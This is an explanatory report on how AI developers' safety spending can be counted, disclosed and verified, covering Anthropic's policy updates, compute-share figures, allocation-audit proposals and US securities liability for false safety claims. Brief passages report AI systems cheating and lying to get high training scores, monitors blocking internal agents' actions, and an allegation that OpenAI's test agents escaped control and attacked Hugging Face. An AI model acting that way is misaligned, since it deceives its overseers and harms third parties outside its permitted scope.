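Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026, introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. According to GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic calls the goals "ambitious but achievable" and promises to report whether it meets them. One goal was to start "moonshot" research projects on security. In April, Anthropic reported that it had launched the projects and replaced that goal with more detailed ones for them.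 It had also completed an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards.

Readers can check whether Anthropic reports starting or finishing safety work, which its financial accounts don't show. The April update did not say how many people or how much compute the projects had. Anthropic could meet a goal to launch a project by assigning it a small team, then cut that team in half. A goal to achieve a particular result is harder to meet on paper, but it still doesn't show what resources the work used.

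The log also records governance changes. Version 3.2, released later that month, allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers. It also formally required Anthropic to brief the trust regularly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which had reached version 3.4 by July, has separate sections on governance and external review.

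A change log can also show that a commitment was weakened. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the person who led the February rewrite took "significant responsibility" for the change. They said that earlier versions had given the impression that Anthropic would pause development on its own under some conditions, and that some old requirements had distorted its safety efforts. The post lets outsiders see what changed and who defends it, even if they disagree with the explanation.

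Anthropic (2026) calls the policy "voluntary", so missing a roadmap goal would not necessarily break a law. According to GovAI, Anthropic says falling short would reflect poorly on the company. The policy does commit Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals if its models reach a threshold for automating AI research.

### How much frameworks say about governance

Most frameworks contain much less than Anthropic's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%.

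The median score for governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, was 20%. A company that matched the best competitor on each governance criterion would have scored 75%. This gap was the widest of the four areas studied. The researchers suggest this may be because companies can borrow governance methods from other industries, while methods for analysing AI risk are still developing.

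The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75%, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The Code's model arrangement includes both roles, so a developer that follows it would have to describe them in the framework it gives the AI Office.

The study also found that some commitments had become weaker over time without a clear justification. Without change logs, outsiders could not easily tell reasonable adaptation from backsliding. Many companies used phrases such as "may consider" when describing major decisions, including pausing development.

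The researchers scored only what companies wrote, so a company with a strong safety department and a short framework would score badly. The scores also involved judgment. The study appeared in December 2025, before SB 53 took effect and Anthropic published version 3.0 of its framework. Later frameworks may contain more detail, though SB 53's single line on internal governance does not require companies to name a risk officer or involve auditors.

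### Who is told, and what the penalties are

In California, New York and Illinois, only the state attorney general can sue for the main penalties. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, or about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. The EU can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. For a developer with annual revenue of $68 billion, 3% would be about $2 billion.

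The table shows the disclosures most likely to reveal a change in who does safety work or who controls it.

| Law | Item disclosed | Recipient | Update trigger | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Internal governance practices, in the framework | Public | Material change to the framework, within 30 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Internal governance practices, in the framework | Public | Material change to the framework, within 30 days | $1 million, then $3 million per repeat violation |
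| New York, RAISE Act | Owners, offices and contacts | Department of Financial Services | Material change, transfer of the model, or two years | $1,000 a day |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Owners, offices and contacts | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Material change, transfer of the model, or one year | $1,000 a day |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2028) | Internal governance practices, in the framework | Public | Material change to the framework, within 30 days | $1 million, then $3 million per repeat violation |
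| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2028) | Audit of internal controls, including senior staff's authority | Public, state agency and attorney general, with redactions | Every year | $1 million, then $3 million per repeat violation |
| EU AI Act, through the Code | Who is responsible for systemic risk, in the framework | AI Office in full; public in summary where necessary | Changes needed to keep the framework up to date | 3% of turnover or €15 million, for breaching the Act |
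| EU AI Act, through the Code | Resources of evaluation teams, in the Model Report | AI Office | New model, material change, or usually six months for top models | 3% of turnover or €15 million, for breaching the Act |

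## How can safety work be measured when it is mixed with other research?

Neither accounting rules nor AI safety laws specify how a developer should count its safety work, so a company that publishes a figure has to choose its own definition. This is difficult when the same research improves both safety and the product. For example, training a model to express uncertainty makes it less likely to mislead a doctor and also makes it a better product.

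### Narrow and broad definitions

A narrow definition counts only work whose main aim is to prevent serious harm. A broad definition counts all work that makes serious harm less likely, including work the company would have paid for anyway to improve its product. The choice of definition strongly affects how much of the work on training models to follow instructions, interpretability and misuse classifiers is counted.

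A newly trained language model has only learned to continue text. Developers commonly turn it into an assistant using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer trains the main model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, helped invent the method at OpenAI. In his introduction to Christiano's lectures, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Rob Wiblin calls it a key technique that made ChatGPT possible.

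According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, developers use the reinforcement learning stage of training to teach models to solve science problems and write code, as well as to be helpful, honest and harmless. A developer using the narrow definition of safety work might count only the part that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, while one using the broad definition might count the whole stage.

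Christiano argues that current training methods produce models that want high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. If he is right, a company using the broad count could report training that adds to the danger as safety spending.

Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model to find out why it gives a particular answer. Anthropic counts this as safety work, along with alignment research and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). The research may uncover a hidden objective, but an engineer could use the same tools to learn why a model makes arithmetic mistakes. To apply the narrow definition, a developer would have to sort projects by purpose, but researchers may not know a project's purpose when they start it.

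A misuse classifier has a clearer purpose, although some classifiers also block spam or enforce commercial terms. Normally only building one counts as research, so a figure for safety's share of research leaves out the compute used to run the classifier. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) treat both misuse safeguards and work that makes systems follow users' instructions as examples of safety and security research, which is close to the broad definition.

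| Work | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to follow instructions | Only training to refuse dangerous requests | All of it |
| Interpretability | Only projects looking for deception or other dangerous behaviour | All of it |
| Misuse classifiers | Only those that block serious harm | All of them, including spam filters |

Suppose an invented developer, Brackwater, uses 1,000 units of compute for research in a month. Alignment experiments and tests for dangerous abilities take 50 units, interpretability 10, instruction training 150 and classifier development 10. The other 780 units go to work with no safety purpose. Half of the interpretability work is meant to detect deception, 10 units of the instruction training are for teaching refusals, and all the classifiers concern serious harm. Brackwater's narrow count is 75 units, or 7.5% of its research compute. Its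 broad count is 220 units, or 22%.

Both percentages would be honest if Brackwater explained how it calculated them. A definition based on purpose relies on what researchers say they are trying to do. One based on effect requires a judgement about whether the work reduced the danger, which may take years to become clear.

### Anthropic's 6% and 12%

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic found that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July went to safety work. Within research led by AI agents, the safety share was about 12%.

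Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, explains that Anthropic counted compute as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally, and therefore called its figures conservative. This rule puts Anthropic's 6% closer to the narrow definition, although a project that mainly served safety and also improved the product would presumably still count as safety work.

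The two percentages also imply that AI-led projects used no more than about half of the research compute. Otherwise, their safety work alone would have exceeded 6% of the total. If they used a quarter, safety would have taken 12% of that quarter and 4% of the rest.

The safety share could be higher for Anthropic's AI-led research than for its human-led research even if people and agents worked on equal numbers of safety projects. Safety research usually needs less compute than very large training runs, as Infobae notes. If people lead most of those runs, the runs would lower the safety share of human-led research.

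#### What 6% might mean in dollars

Anthropic does not report the cost of safety compute in its accounts, but a reader can estimate it roughly. Tom's Hardware estimated from the company's S-1 that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion of compute in the first half of 2026. Six per cent of that is about $356 million, or 4% of Anthropic's total compute cost for the half-year ($8.95 billion) and 2% of its revenue ($16.3 billion).

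The conversion relies on a single week that Anthropic measured after the half-year had ended, and that week may have been unusual. Suppose safety research uses 6 units of compute every week and other research normally uses 94. If a large training run adds 50 units in one week, the safety share falls from 6% to 4%, although safety research still uses the same amount of compute. The share could rise just before a launch, when testing is heaviest.

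The $5.93 billion is an outsider's estimate of a minimum, so the true amount could be higher. It also includes internal use of Claude, some of which may be unrelated to research and would not belong in the base. Rounding matters less, since "about 6%" could mean 5.5% to 6.5%, or $326 million to $385 million.

Pay may be the largest omission. By the same outside estimates, Anthropic's half-year costs apart from compute, including pay and offices, were up to $5.5 billion. If a tenth of that were for safety work, it would add up to $550 million, which could be more than the cost of the safety compute. Nobody outside the company knows the proportion, but it could well be higher than 6%, since a safety researcher may use far fewer chips than someone training a large model.

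Some news reports could lead readers to a very different amount. Ghaffary wrote in the Bloomberg story *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that between 6% and 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went towards safety monitoring. That wording changes the base from research compute to all compute and narrows a wide range of safety work to monitoring. Applying 12% to the whole compute bill for the half-year would give about $1.1 billion, three times the estimate above. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gave 12% as AI-led research's share of all research compute, which would not measure how much of that research concerned safety.

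The 6% also cannot be compared with OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20% for its Superalignment team, which was a share of all the compute OpenAI had secured by then. Comparisons with Anthropic's own later figures should be more useful. According to Soni, Anthropic intends to publish the measurements regularly. It also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor the measurements. Anthropic expects the numbers to shift if developers agree to slow down together, so a later rise in the safety share could result from such an agreement reducing capability research.

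### Counting publications

Outsiders without access to a company's compute records can count what it publishes. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) did this for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It covered 59 OpenAI blog posts from 2016 to 2025, 86 Anthropic posts from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers from DeepMind's index, which began in 2023. A Google language model estimated from each title the probability that the work concerned safety, capabilities or something else. The analysis then rounded the safety probability to a yes or no and fitted a smooth trend for each company.

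The safety share of Anthropic's posts fell clearly over time, while OpenAI's rose and DeepMind's appeared to rise slightly. Many people in the field would have expected the reverse, given Anthropic's reputation. The author suggested that Anthropic's amount of safety research might not have changed and that its product teams might have started publishing more.

Several features of the method make the trends weak evidence about resources. It counts a short blog post the same as a paper that took 20 people a year. Anthropic's 86 posts average about 17 a year, so one extra safety post in a typical year would change that year's safety share by about six percentage points. For OpenAI, with about six posts a year, one post would change it by about 17 points. Rounding also removes mixed cases. If the language model gave a title a 45% chance of being about safety and a 40% chance of being about capabilities,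 the analysis counted it as not about safety.

The publication count uses different sources for each company. DeepMind's index includes scientific papers that have little to do with its Gemini models, which lowers its safety share. Anthropic publishes much of its alignment research only on a separate blog, which the count apparently missed. All three companies have a commercial reason to keep their best methods for improving models secret and less reason to hide safety results, so a count of publications can overstate the share of a company's frontier research that goes to safety.

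### Counting people and their time

A headcount would capture work that uses little compute, but it has the same boundary problem. Suppose 200 people at Brackwater work only on safety and another 400 spend a quarter of their time on it. Brackwater could report 200 people, 600 people or the equivalent of 300 full-time staff. The last figure is the most informative, but calculating it requires knowing how staff divide their time. Facebook's 2021 figure of 40,000 people in "safety and security" shows how large a broad count can be. Anthropic's S-1 gives only its total headcount.

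Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures for tracking how far AI has automated AI research and how this affects human oversight. Four of them would also help count safety spending, though they were not designed for that.

| Measure | What a company would record | Main work still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | Hours on different research activities, through automatic time-tracking | Software and privacy protections |
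| Researcher headcount | Number, seniority and performance of AI researchers | Collecting and presenting existing data |
| Compute distribution | Share of compute used for each research activity | Systems to classify compute use |
| Capital share | Compute spending as a percentage of all AI research spending | Calculating and reporting the figure |

Chan and colleagues think the headcount, compute and capital measures would be relatively straightforward for companies, while time-tracking would take somewhat more effort. They suggest that outside groups could start estimating headcount and compute distribution from public sources. They also propose that governments could collect compute distribution and capital share confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals. Publishing only totals would protect companies' secrets, but it would not show whether one developer had cut its safety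 work while another had expanded its own.

The paper recommends combining its measures, which could account for the pay that the 6% figure leaves out. Suppose compute makes up 60% of Brackwater's research spending and pay the other 40%. If safety takes 6% of the compute and 15% of the pay, its share of all research spending is 0.6 × 6% + 0.4 × 15%, or 9.6%. To publish this figure, Brackwater would need the compute distribution, the capital share and the division of researchers' time, and would have to apply the same definition of safety to researchers' time and compute.

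Automation makes headcounts harder to interpret each year. Chan and colleagues treat a fall in the number of researchers as a possible sign that AI is doing more of the work, and as a possible loss of oversight capacity. A smaller safety team might therefore be doing more research with AI agents, or checking less of what those agents produce. The team's compute use would help readers tell which only if they also knew how much time the remaining staff spent on review.

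None of these figures measures whether the work succeeds. Anthropic's data on its internal AI agents come closer because they show what its safeguards do. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time, and the company screened every action before an agent carried it out. Soni reports that Anthropic blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions that month, which comes to at least 21,000 blocked actions. A separate monitor checks records afterward and flags one or two in every thousand for further analysis, according to Infobae.

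Those numbers show that Anthropic was running its monitors on a large scale. But if the proportion of blocked actions fell next year, it could be because the agents were behaving better or because the monitors were missing more actions they should have blocked.

### Logging and classifying all compute

To produce its figure, Anthropic had to sort its research compute by purpose. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a common method that any developer could use to sort all its compute. Their main aim is to help governments or companies slow the development of more capable AI, and safety researchers could use some of the chips this would free. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost every plan for slowing development, other than switching off the chips, depends on reports of this kind,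 though he has medium confidence in the argument.

A company would first log every job that runs on its chips, including the chip type, the time, the number of chip-hours and the person or account responsible. For a research job, it would also record the code, the data, any agent that launched the job, and any other jobs or agents the job started. For each use of a finished model, it would record which model was used and whether the answers would later feed into training. It would link each monitoring job to the work being checked. These records would let an auditor trace a safety test back to its purpose even if an AI agent had launched it.

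Chips differ greatly in speed, so the company would convert the hours into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. The conversion can change the safety share considerably. Suppose a safety team uses 100,000 hours on H100s, while other researchers use 900,000 hours on newer chips. Safety's share of the raw hours is 10%. If each newer chip is as fast as three H100s, the share is 3.6% after conversion, and if it is as fast as four, the share is 2.7%. Dean and Larsen therefore propose that companies publish their conversion ratios.

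Software and human reviewers would then classify the jobs. Dean and Larsen put a job under "capabilities" if it has any positive effect on what models can do, even if it also improves safety. This is stricter than Anthropic's rule. A project that mainly made a model more honest but also slightly improved its answers would probably count towards Anthropic's 6% but would fall outside Dean and Larsen's safety-related category.

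Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, argue that a strict rule suits a limit on capability research, because counting a harmless project as capability research is a smaller mistake than missing one that speeds up AI. They accept that the boundary is too fuzzy to classify every project perfectly, and aim for rules that reasonable experts would apply the same way. They also think it matters little how the rules treat activities that use very little compute.

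That last principle is less suitable for investors and safety researchers, because a team of 50 people studying deception might use hardly any compute and still cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Westover and Sheffield add that dropping the exemption for narrow safety activities could make their definition easier to apply. A company would then count its safety research as capability research, and its reporting would show no safety share.

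Dean and Larsen give an example of what a company might report.

| Use of compute | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Idle chips | 7% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Non-capabilities research | 4% |
| Serving customers, with the results also used in training | 2% |

In this example, non-capabilities research takes 4% of all compute but 5.9% of research compute, close to Anthropic's share. If a company counted the classifiers too, it could say that 8% of its compute went to safety. Because the method puts classifiers on their own line, readers could at least tell which of these percentages they were looking at.

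The "non-capabilities" category omits safety research that also improves models, and it could include work on product features unrelated to safety. Lifland's version gives safety research its own category, which would be more useful to an investor but would require the company to answer the harder question of what counts as safety research.

Under the proposal, the company would publish its results every two weeks or so, along with short descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects to help readers judge what the category contains. The projects would be chosen at random, with those that use more compute more likely to appear. If 24 of the 30 were clearly about safety, a reader could estimate that safety made up 80% of the category's compute, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 63% to 90%. If the category took 4% of all compute, safety research would account for about 2.5% to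 3.6% of the total.

Dean and Larsen want developers to disclose their safety work through a channel that penalises false statements. An outside auditor would verify the disclosure. The company would also publish its method, its likely mistakes, its estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve.

They consider the basic version of their method too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to misreport. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. This is an estimate for a system that developers have not yet set up, and its meaning depends on what the 6% is a percentage of. If it is a percentage of a company's total compute, the possible error is larger than the whole 4% that goes to non-capabilities research in their example.

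A six-point error might be acceptable for enforcing a slowdown. In Dean and Larsen's example, the slowdown cuts capabilities compute from 66% of the total (including the customer work used in training) to 20%, and an auditor could detect most of that change despite the error. An investor checking whether safety research had fallen from 4% to 2% would need a much more accurate count.

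## What happens if a company misreports its safety work?

A developer may misreport a figure for its safety work through an honest mistake, carelessness or fraud. In the United States, the consequences depend largely on where the figure appears, because different rules apply to share offerings, a listed company's other statements and a private company's statements.

### Where the statement appears

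The strictest rule is Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers registration statements such as the S-1. Under the U.S. Code's *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*, buyers can sue if the document, when it took effect, misstated a material fact or left out one that a rule required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. Buyers don't have to prove that the company intended to defraud them or that they relied on the statement, according to Hunton's *Omnicare Clarifies Standards for Liability for Statements of Opinion Under Section 11*. The company is liable even for an innocent mistake. Its directors, the executives who signed the document and the banks that sold the shares can also be liable unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care.

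Damages depend on the fall in the share price. Suppose a developer sells shares at $100, and they drop to $70 after it corrects a false safety figure in its registration statement. If the developer proves that weak sales caused $25 of the fall, buyers would recover $5 a share. They would recover nothing if the figure was true when the statement took effect and became false only because the developer cut its safety team a week later.

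Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general anti-fraud rule, covers any purchase or sale of a security, as *Private Liability Under Federal Securities Laws* explains. It applies to annual reports, calls with investors and blog posts. Investors who sue must prove that the company knowingly or recklessly made a materially false or misleading statement, that they relied on it and that it caused their loss. Since a 1995 reform, they must also set out facts suggesting intent or recklessness before they can see the company's internal documents. A 10-K can also come under the stricter rule if the company later sells shares or bonds with a registration statement that incorporates the 10-K.

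Rule 10b-5 also applies to private companies. In 2018 the SEC charged the blood-testing company Theranos, which never listed its shares, with raising more than $700 million by fraud. But a reader of OpenAI's blog who has never bought or sold its shares has no claim under securities law. That reader depends on consumer protection law or on state officials, who can also enforce rules such as SB 53's ban on misleading statements.

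| | Registration statement | Listed company's other statements | Private company's blog post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main securities rule | Section 11 | Rule 10b-5 | Rule 10b-5 |
| Proof of intent or recklessness | Not needed against the company | Needed | Needed |
| Proof that the investor relied on the statement | Usually not needed | Courts usually presume it if the shares trade in an efficient market | Each investor normally has to prove it |

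To recover under Section 11, buyers must show that their own shares were registered under the faulty registration statement, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023). This is usually easy in the first months after an IPO, because insiders have agreed not to sell and every share on the market comes from the offering. But Anthropic let its staff sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, as Dina (2026) reported in *An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite*. Someone who bought on Nasdaq that day may have received an employee's share that the S-1 did not cover, and trading records rarely identify individual shares. Investors who bought directly in the offering don't have this problem.

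SpaceX's shareholders face greater obstacles. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX’s Novel Shareholder Dispute-Resolution Bylaws Could Have Far-Reaching Implications*, the company's bylaws send Section 11 claims to the Texas Business Court and Rule 10b-5 claims ultimately to private arbitration. In both places, they forbid shareholders from suing together in a class action. An investor who bought 100 shares at the $135 offering price and lost 10% would have to pursue the $1,350 loss alone, and the lawyers' fees would cost more than the investor could recover.

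The SEC used to keep companies with mandatory arbitration clauses from going public by refusing to speed up their registration, according to Simpson Thacher (2025). It dropped that policy in September 2025. Lawyers expect shareholders to challenge SpaceX's arbitration bylaws in court. *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that the company could also face an impractical number of separate arbitrations. The bylaws do not bind the SEC, which can still bring its own case.

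### Four sentences about safety

Courts dismiss many securities cases early, often because of the type of statement involved. Four invented sentences from Brackwater show how courts might distinguish between safety claims.

A company would rarely be liable for saying "Safety is our top priority" because courts treat such language as puffery, meaning promotion too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a claim over a health insurer's general statements about integrity and compliance, even though regulators had found serious failings. If a developer halved its safety team, a shareholder would still struggle to prove the statement false. Saying "We never release a model that fails a safety test" would be riskier because a court could check it against test results.

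"We spend 20% of compute on safety" is a statement of fact. Brackwater would be in trouble if the error was material and no reasonable count came near 20%. The case is harder when the figure depends on an unusual definition, such as the broad count that put safety at 22% of Brackwater's research compute instead of 7.5%. If Brackwater used that count without explaining it, investors could argue that it had told a half-truth. They would have to prove that someone meant to mislead them if the figure appeared in a 10-K, but not if it appeared in an S-1. In a 10-K case, an internal email warning that the definition was too generous could decide the outcome.

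Different rules apply to a promise such as "We will spend 20% of compute on safety". A 1995 law protects listed companies' forecasts if they come with suitable warnings, or if investors cannot prove that the speaker knew they were false. It excludes statements made in IPOs and those by companies that do not yet file regular reports, such as OpenAI when it made its Superalignment promise in 2023. Even without that protection, an investor claiming fraud would have to show that the company never meant to keep its promise or already knew that it couldn't, because breaking a promise is not fraud in itself.

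"We believe our safeguards are adequate" is an opinion, and the Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. In that case, pension funds sued a pharmacy company that had said in a registration statement that it believed its contracts were lawful. The government later sued the company over some of those contracts. Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *U.S. Supreme Court Unanimously Reverses Sixth Circuit* quotes Justice Elena Kagan's contrast between "the coffee is hot" and "I think the coffee is hot".

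An opinion can still create liability if the speaker doesn't hold it. It can also mislead by leaving out facts about how the company reached it. The U.S. Supreme Court (2015) explained that a statement of opinion may imply that the company made some inquiry or had certain knowledge. Brackwater's sentence could therefore mislead investors if the company had never tested the safeguards, or if its head of testing had refused to approve them. One junior researcher's objection would probably not be enough, because reasonable investors don't expect every fact to support an opinion.

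A company can mislead investors by warning that something could happen when it already has, for example by writing "our models could gain unauthorised access to other companies' systems" after a model has done so. In 2018 Alphabet discovered that a software flaw in its Google+ social network had exposed users' private data, but it told investors in its next two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled in 2021 that shareholders could sue over this, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

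The Ninth Circuit ruled against Facebook in 2023. The company had warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data when the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had already done so. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question, so the ruling stands. In a 2015 case about the restaurant company Yum! Brands, a different appeals court said that investors read risk factors as warnings about the future, not reports on the present. A developer outside the Ninth Circuit's territory might therefore fare better. Anthropic avoids the problem by stating in its S-1 that its models have already misbehaved.

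A rare incident can still be material. In *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011), a company had not disclosed reports that its cold remedy destroyed some users' sense of smell, and it argued that the reports were too few to be statistically significant. The Supreme Court refused to make statistical significance the test for materiality. By the same reasoning, Brackwater could not dismiss a single serious break-in merely because its models had behaved well in millions of other sessions.

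### When a company says nothing

If Brackwater published none of these sentences and cut its safety team, shareholders would have much less to sue over. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), investors sued a company that had not discussed how an international limit on sulphur in shipping fuel could hurt its oil storage business. They argued that Item 303, the rule on explaining results and known trends, had required it to. The U.S. Supreme Court held that failing to make a required disclosure does not by itself support a private claim under Rule 10b-5(b), which covers misleading statements. Investors must show that the omission made something the company did say misleading.

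Patterson Belknap's *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab* explains that investors can still sue over half-truths after the decision, and may be able to sue over a required fact missing from a registration statement. It adds that the SEC can still act on disclosures missing from regular reports. If a change in safety spending were material enough for Item 303 to require an explanation, leaving it out of an S-1 registration statement would therefore be riskier than leaving it out of a 10-K annual report. In most cases, as with the spending figures discussed earlier, a developer could argue that no rule required the disclosure.

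### Safety claims in other industries

Mining, oil and aircraft companies have paid large sums over statements about safety, usually after people died. An explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine killed 29 miners in April 2010. Federal investigators found that the company had recorded hazards in internal reports but left them out of the official safety books. Shareholders sued over Massey's claims about its safety record, and its new owner settled for $265 million. Prosecutors also charged the former chief executive, Don Blankenship, over statements to investors after the explosion. A jury acquitted him of those charges in 2015 but convicted him of conspiring to break mine safety rules, and he served a year in prison.

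BP's case shows how hard it can be for investors to win damages over misleading safety claims. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010, which killed 11 people, BP paid $525 million to settle SEC charges that it had understated how fast oil was leaking. It also paid $175 million to investors who had bought shares after the spill began. Investors who had bought earlier, when BP was describing improvements to its safety systems, could not sue as a class. An appeals court noted that some of them might have bought the shares even if they had known an accident was more likely. AI investors could face the same objection, since many buy shares in developers despite pages of warnings.

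Boeing settled with the SEC in 2022 for $200 million, about 0.3% of its revenue that year, over its statements about the safety of the 737 MAX. After one of the planes crashed in 2018, the company said publicly that the aircraft was as safe as any that had ever flown. The SEC found that Boeing already knew a flight control system posed a safety problem and was redesigning it. A second crash followed, and the two crashes killed 346 people. The SEC accused Boeing of negligence, which is easier to prove than the intent or recklessness that private investors must show under Rule 10b-5. Shareholders also sued the directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee aircraft safety, and settled for $237.5 million.

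The SEC relied partly on sustainability reports in its case against Vale, a Brazilian mining company whose dam at Brumadinho collapsed in 2019, killing 270 people. The SEC alleged that Vale had manipulated safety audits and obtained false certificates while assuring investors that its dams were stable. Vale paid $55.9 million in 2023. The case is relevant to AI developers because it shows that the SEC can act on claims in a voluntary report if investors rely on them.

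All four cases followed a disaster that prompted investigators to collect internal documents. A developer that exaggerated its safety work but had no serious incident might never face the same scrutiny.

### Cases against AI developers

As of early December 2026, no frontier developer appears to have faced a shareholder suit or an SEC enforcement case over its statements about safety work. But AI-related securities class actions are increasing. Cornerstone Research counted seven in 2023, 16 in 2025 and 15 in the first half of 2026, according to The Legal 500's *When AI Hype Meets The Courtroom* (2026). Most concern exaggerated products, the cost of AI spending or schemes to push up share prices. The article also cites a Bloomberg Law report that the SEC under Paul Atkins has stepped back from cases over exaggerated AI claims.

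The closest investor complaint concerns SpaceX. In June, days after the company's listing, the shareholder group SOC Investment Group wrote to the SEC that the filing had left out the departure of xAI's co-founders, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). The complaint was a letter rather than a lawsuit, and the departures alone are not evidence about safety work. That month a former xAI engineer, Devin Kim, sued the company in California, claiming it fired him for raising concerns about the safety of its Grok chatbot. Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that he had been due to present safety issues to the company's leaders. His is an employment case, but a court could release documents that investors would want to see.

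In November a shareholder sued Alphabet's directors on the company's behalf over AI, as Boeing's shareholders had over aircraft safety. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* describes claims about copyright and the use of people's images and voices, not dangerous models.

The Texas attorney general sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in October under the state's deceptive trade practices law, alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while its safeguards failed to protect users, including children. The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*). Texas does not have to show that anyone lost money on shares.

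California's November case is closer to safety work because it concerns how OpenAI tested its models. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI told the public its experiments were under strict control and constant oversight, while missing or ignoring signs that its agents had escaped. The state says OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face only when the victim told it, and later admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report and an independent one, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab had found, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

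If a listed developer had made the same assurances without knowing of the escapes, it could argue under Rule 10b-5 that it believed its own statements, and investors would have to show that it had been reckless not to check. Under Section 11, an honest belief would not excuse a false statement of fact.

### Who could catch an error

An independent auditor tests the notes to the accounts, so a safety expense in the segment note would get some scrutiny. The auditor could compare it with the ledgers and with reports to the chief operating decision maker (CODM). But auditors look for errors that are material to the accounts as a whole. For a loss-making company, they often start with a threshold of 0.5% to 1% of revenue, which for Brackwater would be $50 million to $100 million. An auditor might therefore accept a $40 million error in Brackwater's $600 million safety line, unless it had a particular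 reason to treat that line as sensitive.

Auditors check the narrative parts of an annual report only for conflicts with the accounts. If they find a material conflict and the company refuses to correct it, they can draw attention to it in their report, withhold the report or resign. They would probably find no conflict with a claim that 20% of compute goes to safety, because the accounts do not divide compute by purpose. The banks that sell shares in an IPO have more reason to check such a claim, since they may have to prove in court that they investigated. They could ask for the logs of computing jobs, though they would need technical help to judge how the company had classified the jobs.

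SEC staff don't inspect a company's offices or computers, but they can compare its documents and ask about differences in comment letters. In a 2021 sample letter on climate change, they asked why a company's social responsibility report contained more detail than its SEC filings. They could ask a developer the same question about a safety figure that appeared only on its blog.

Employees are the most likely to know that a figure is wrong. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in a successful case with penalties above $1 million, and its rules forbid companies from obstructing anyone who wants to report a possible breach of securities law. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's staff agreements broke these rules by requiring employees to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities and to waive their right to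 whistleblower payments. OpenAI said that its policies protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit paperwork.

The SEC has fined companies over such agreements without showing that the agreements silenced anyone. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees give up whistleblower awards. Being private would therefore not have exempted OpenAI from the rule.

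However, the programme does not cover a researcher's concern that a model is dangerous unless the company has also misled investors or broken another securities rule. If the company has published nothing specific about its safety work, there may be no false statement to report.

### Does liability make companies say less?

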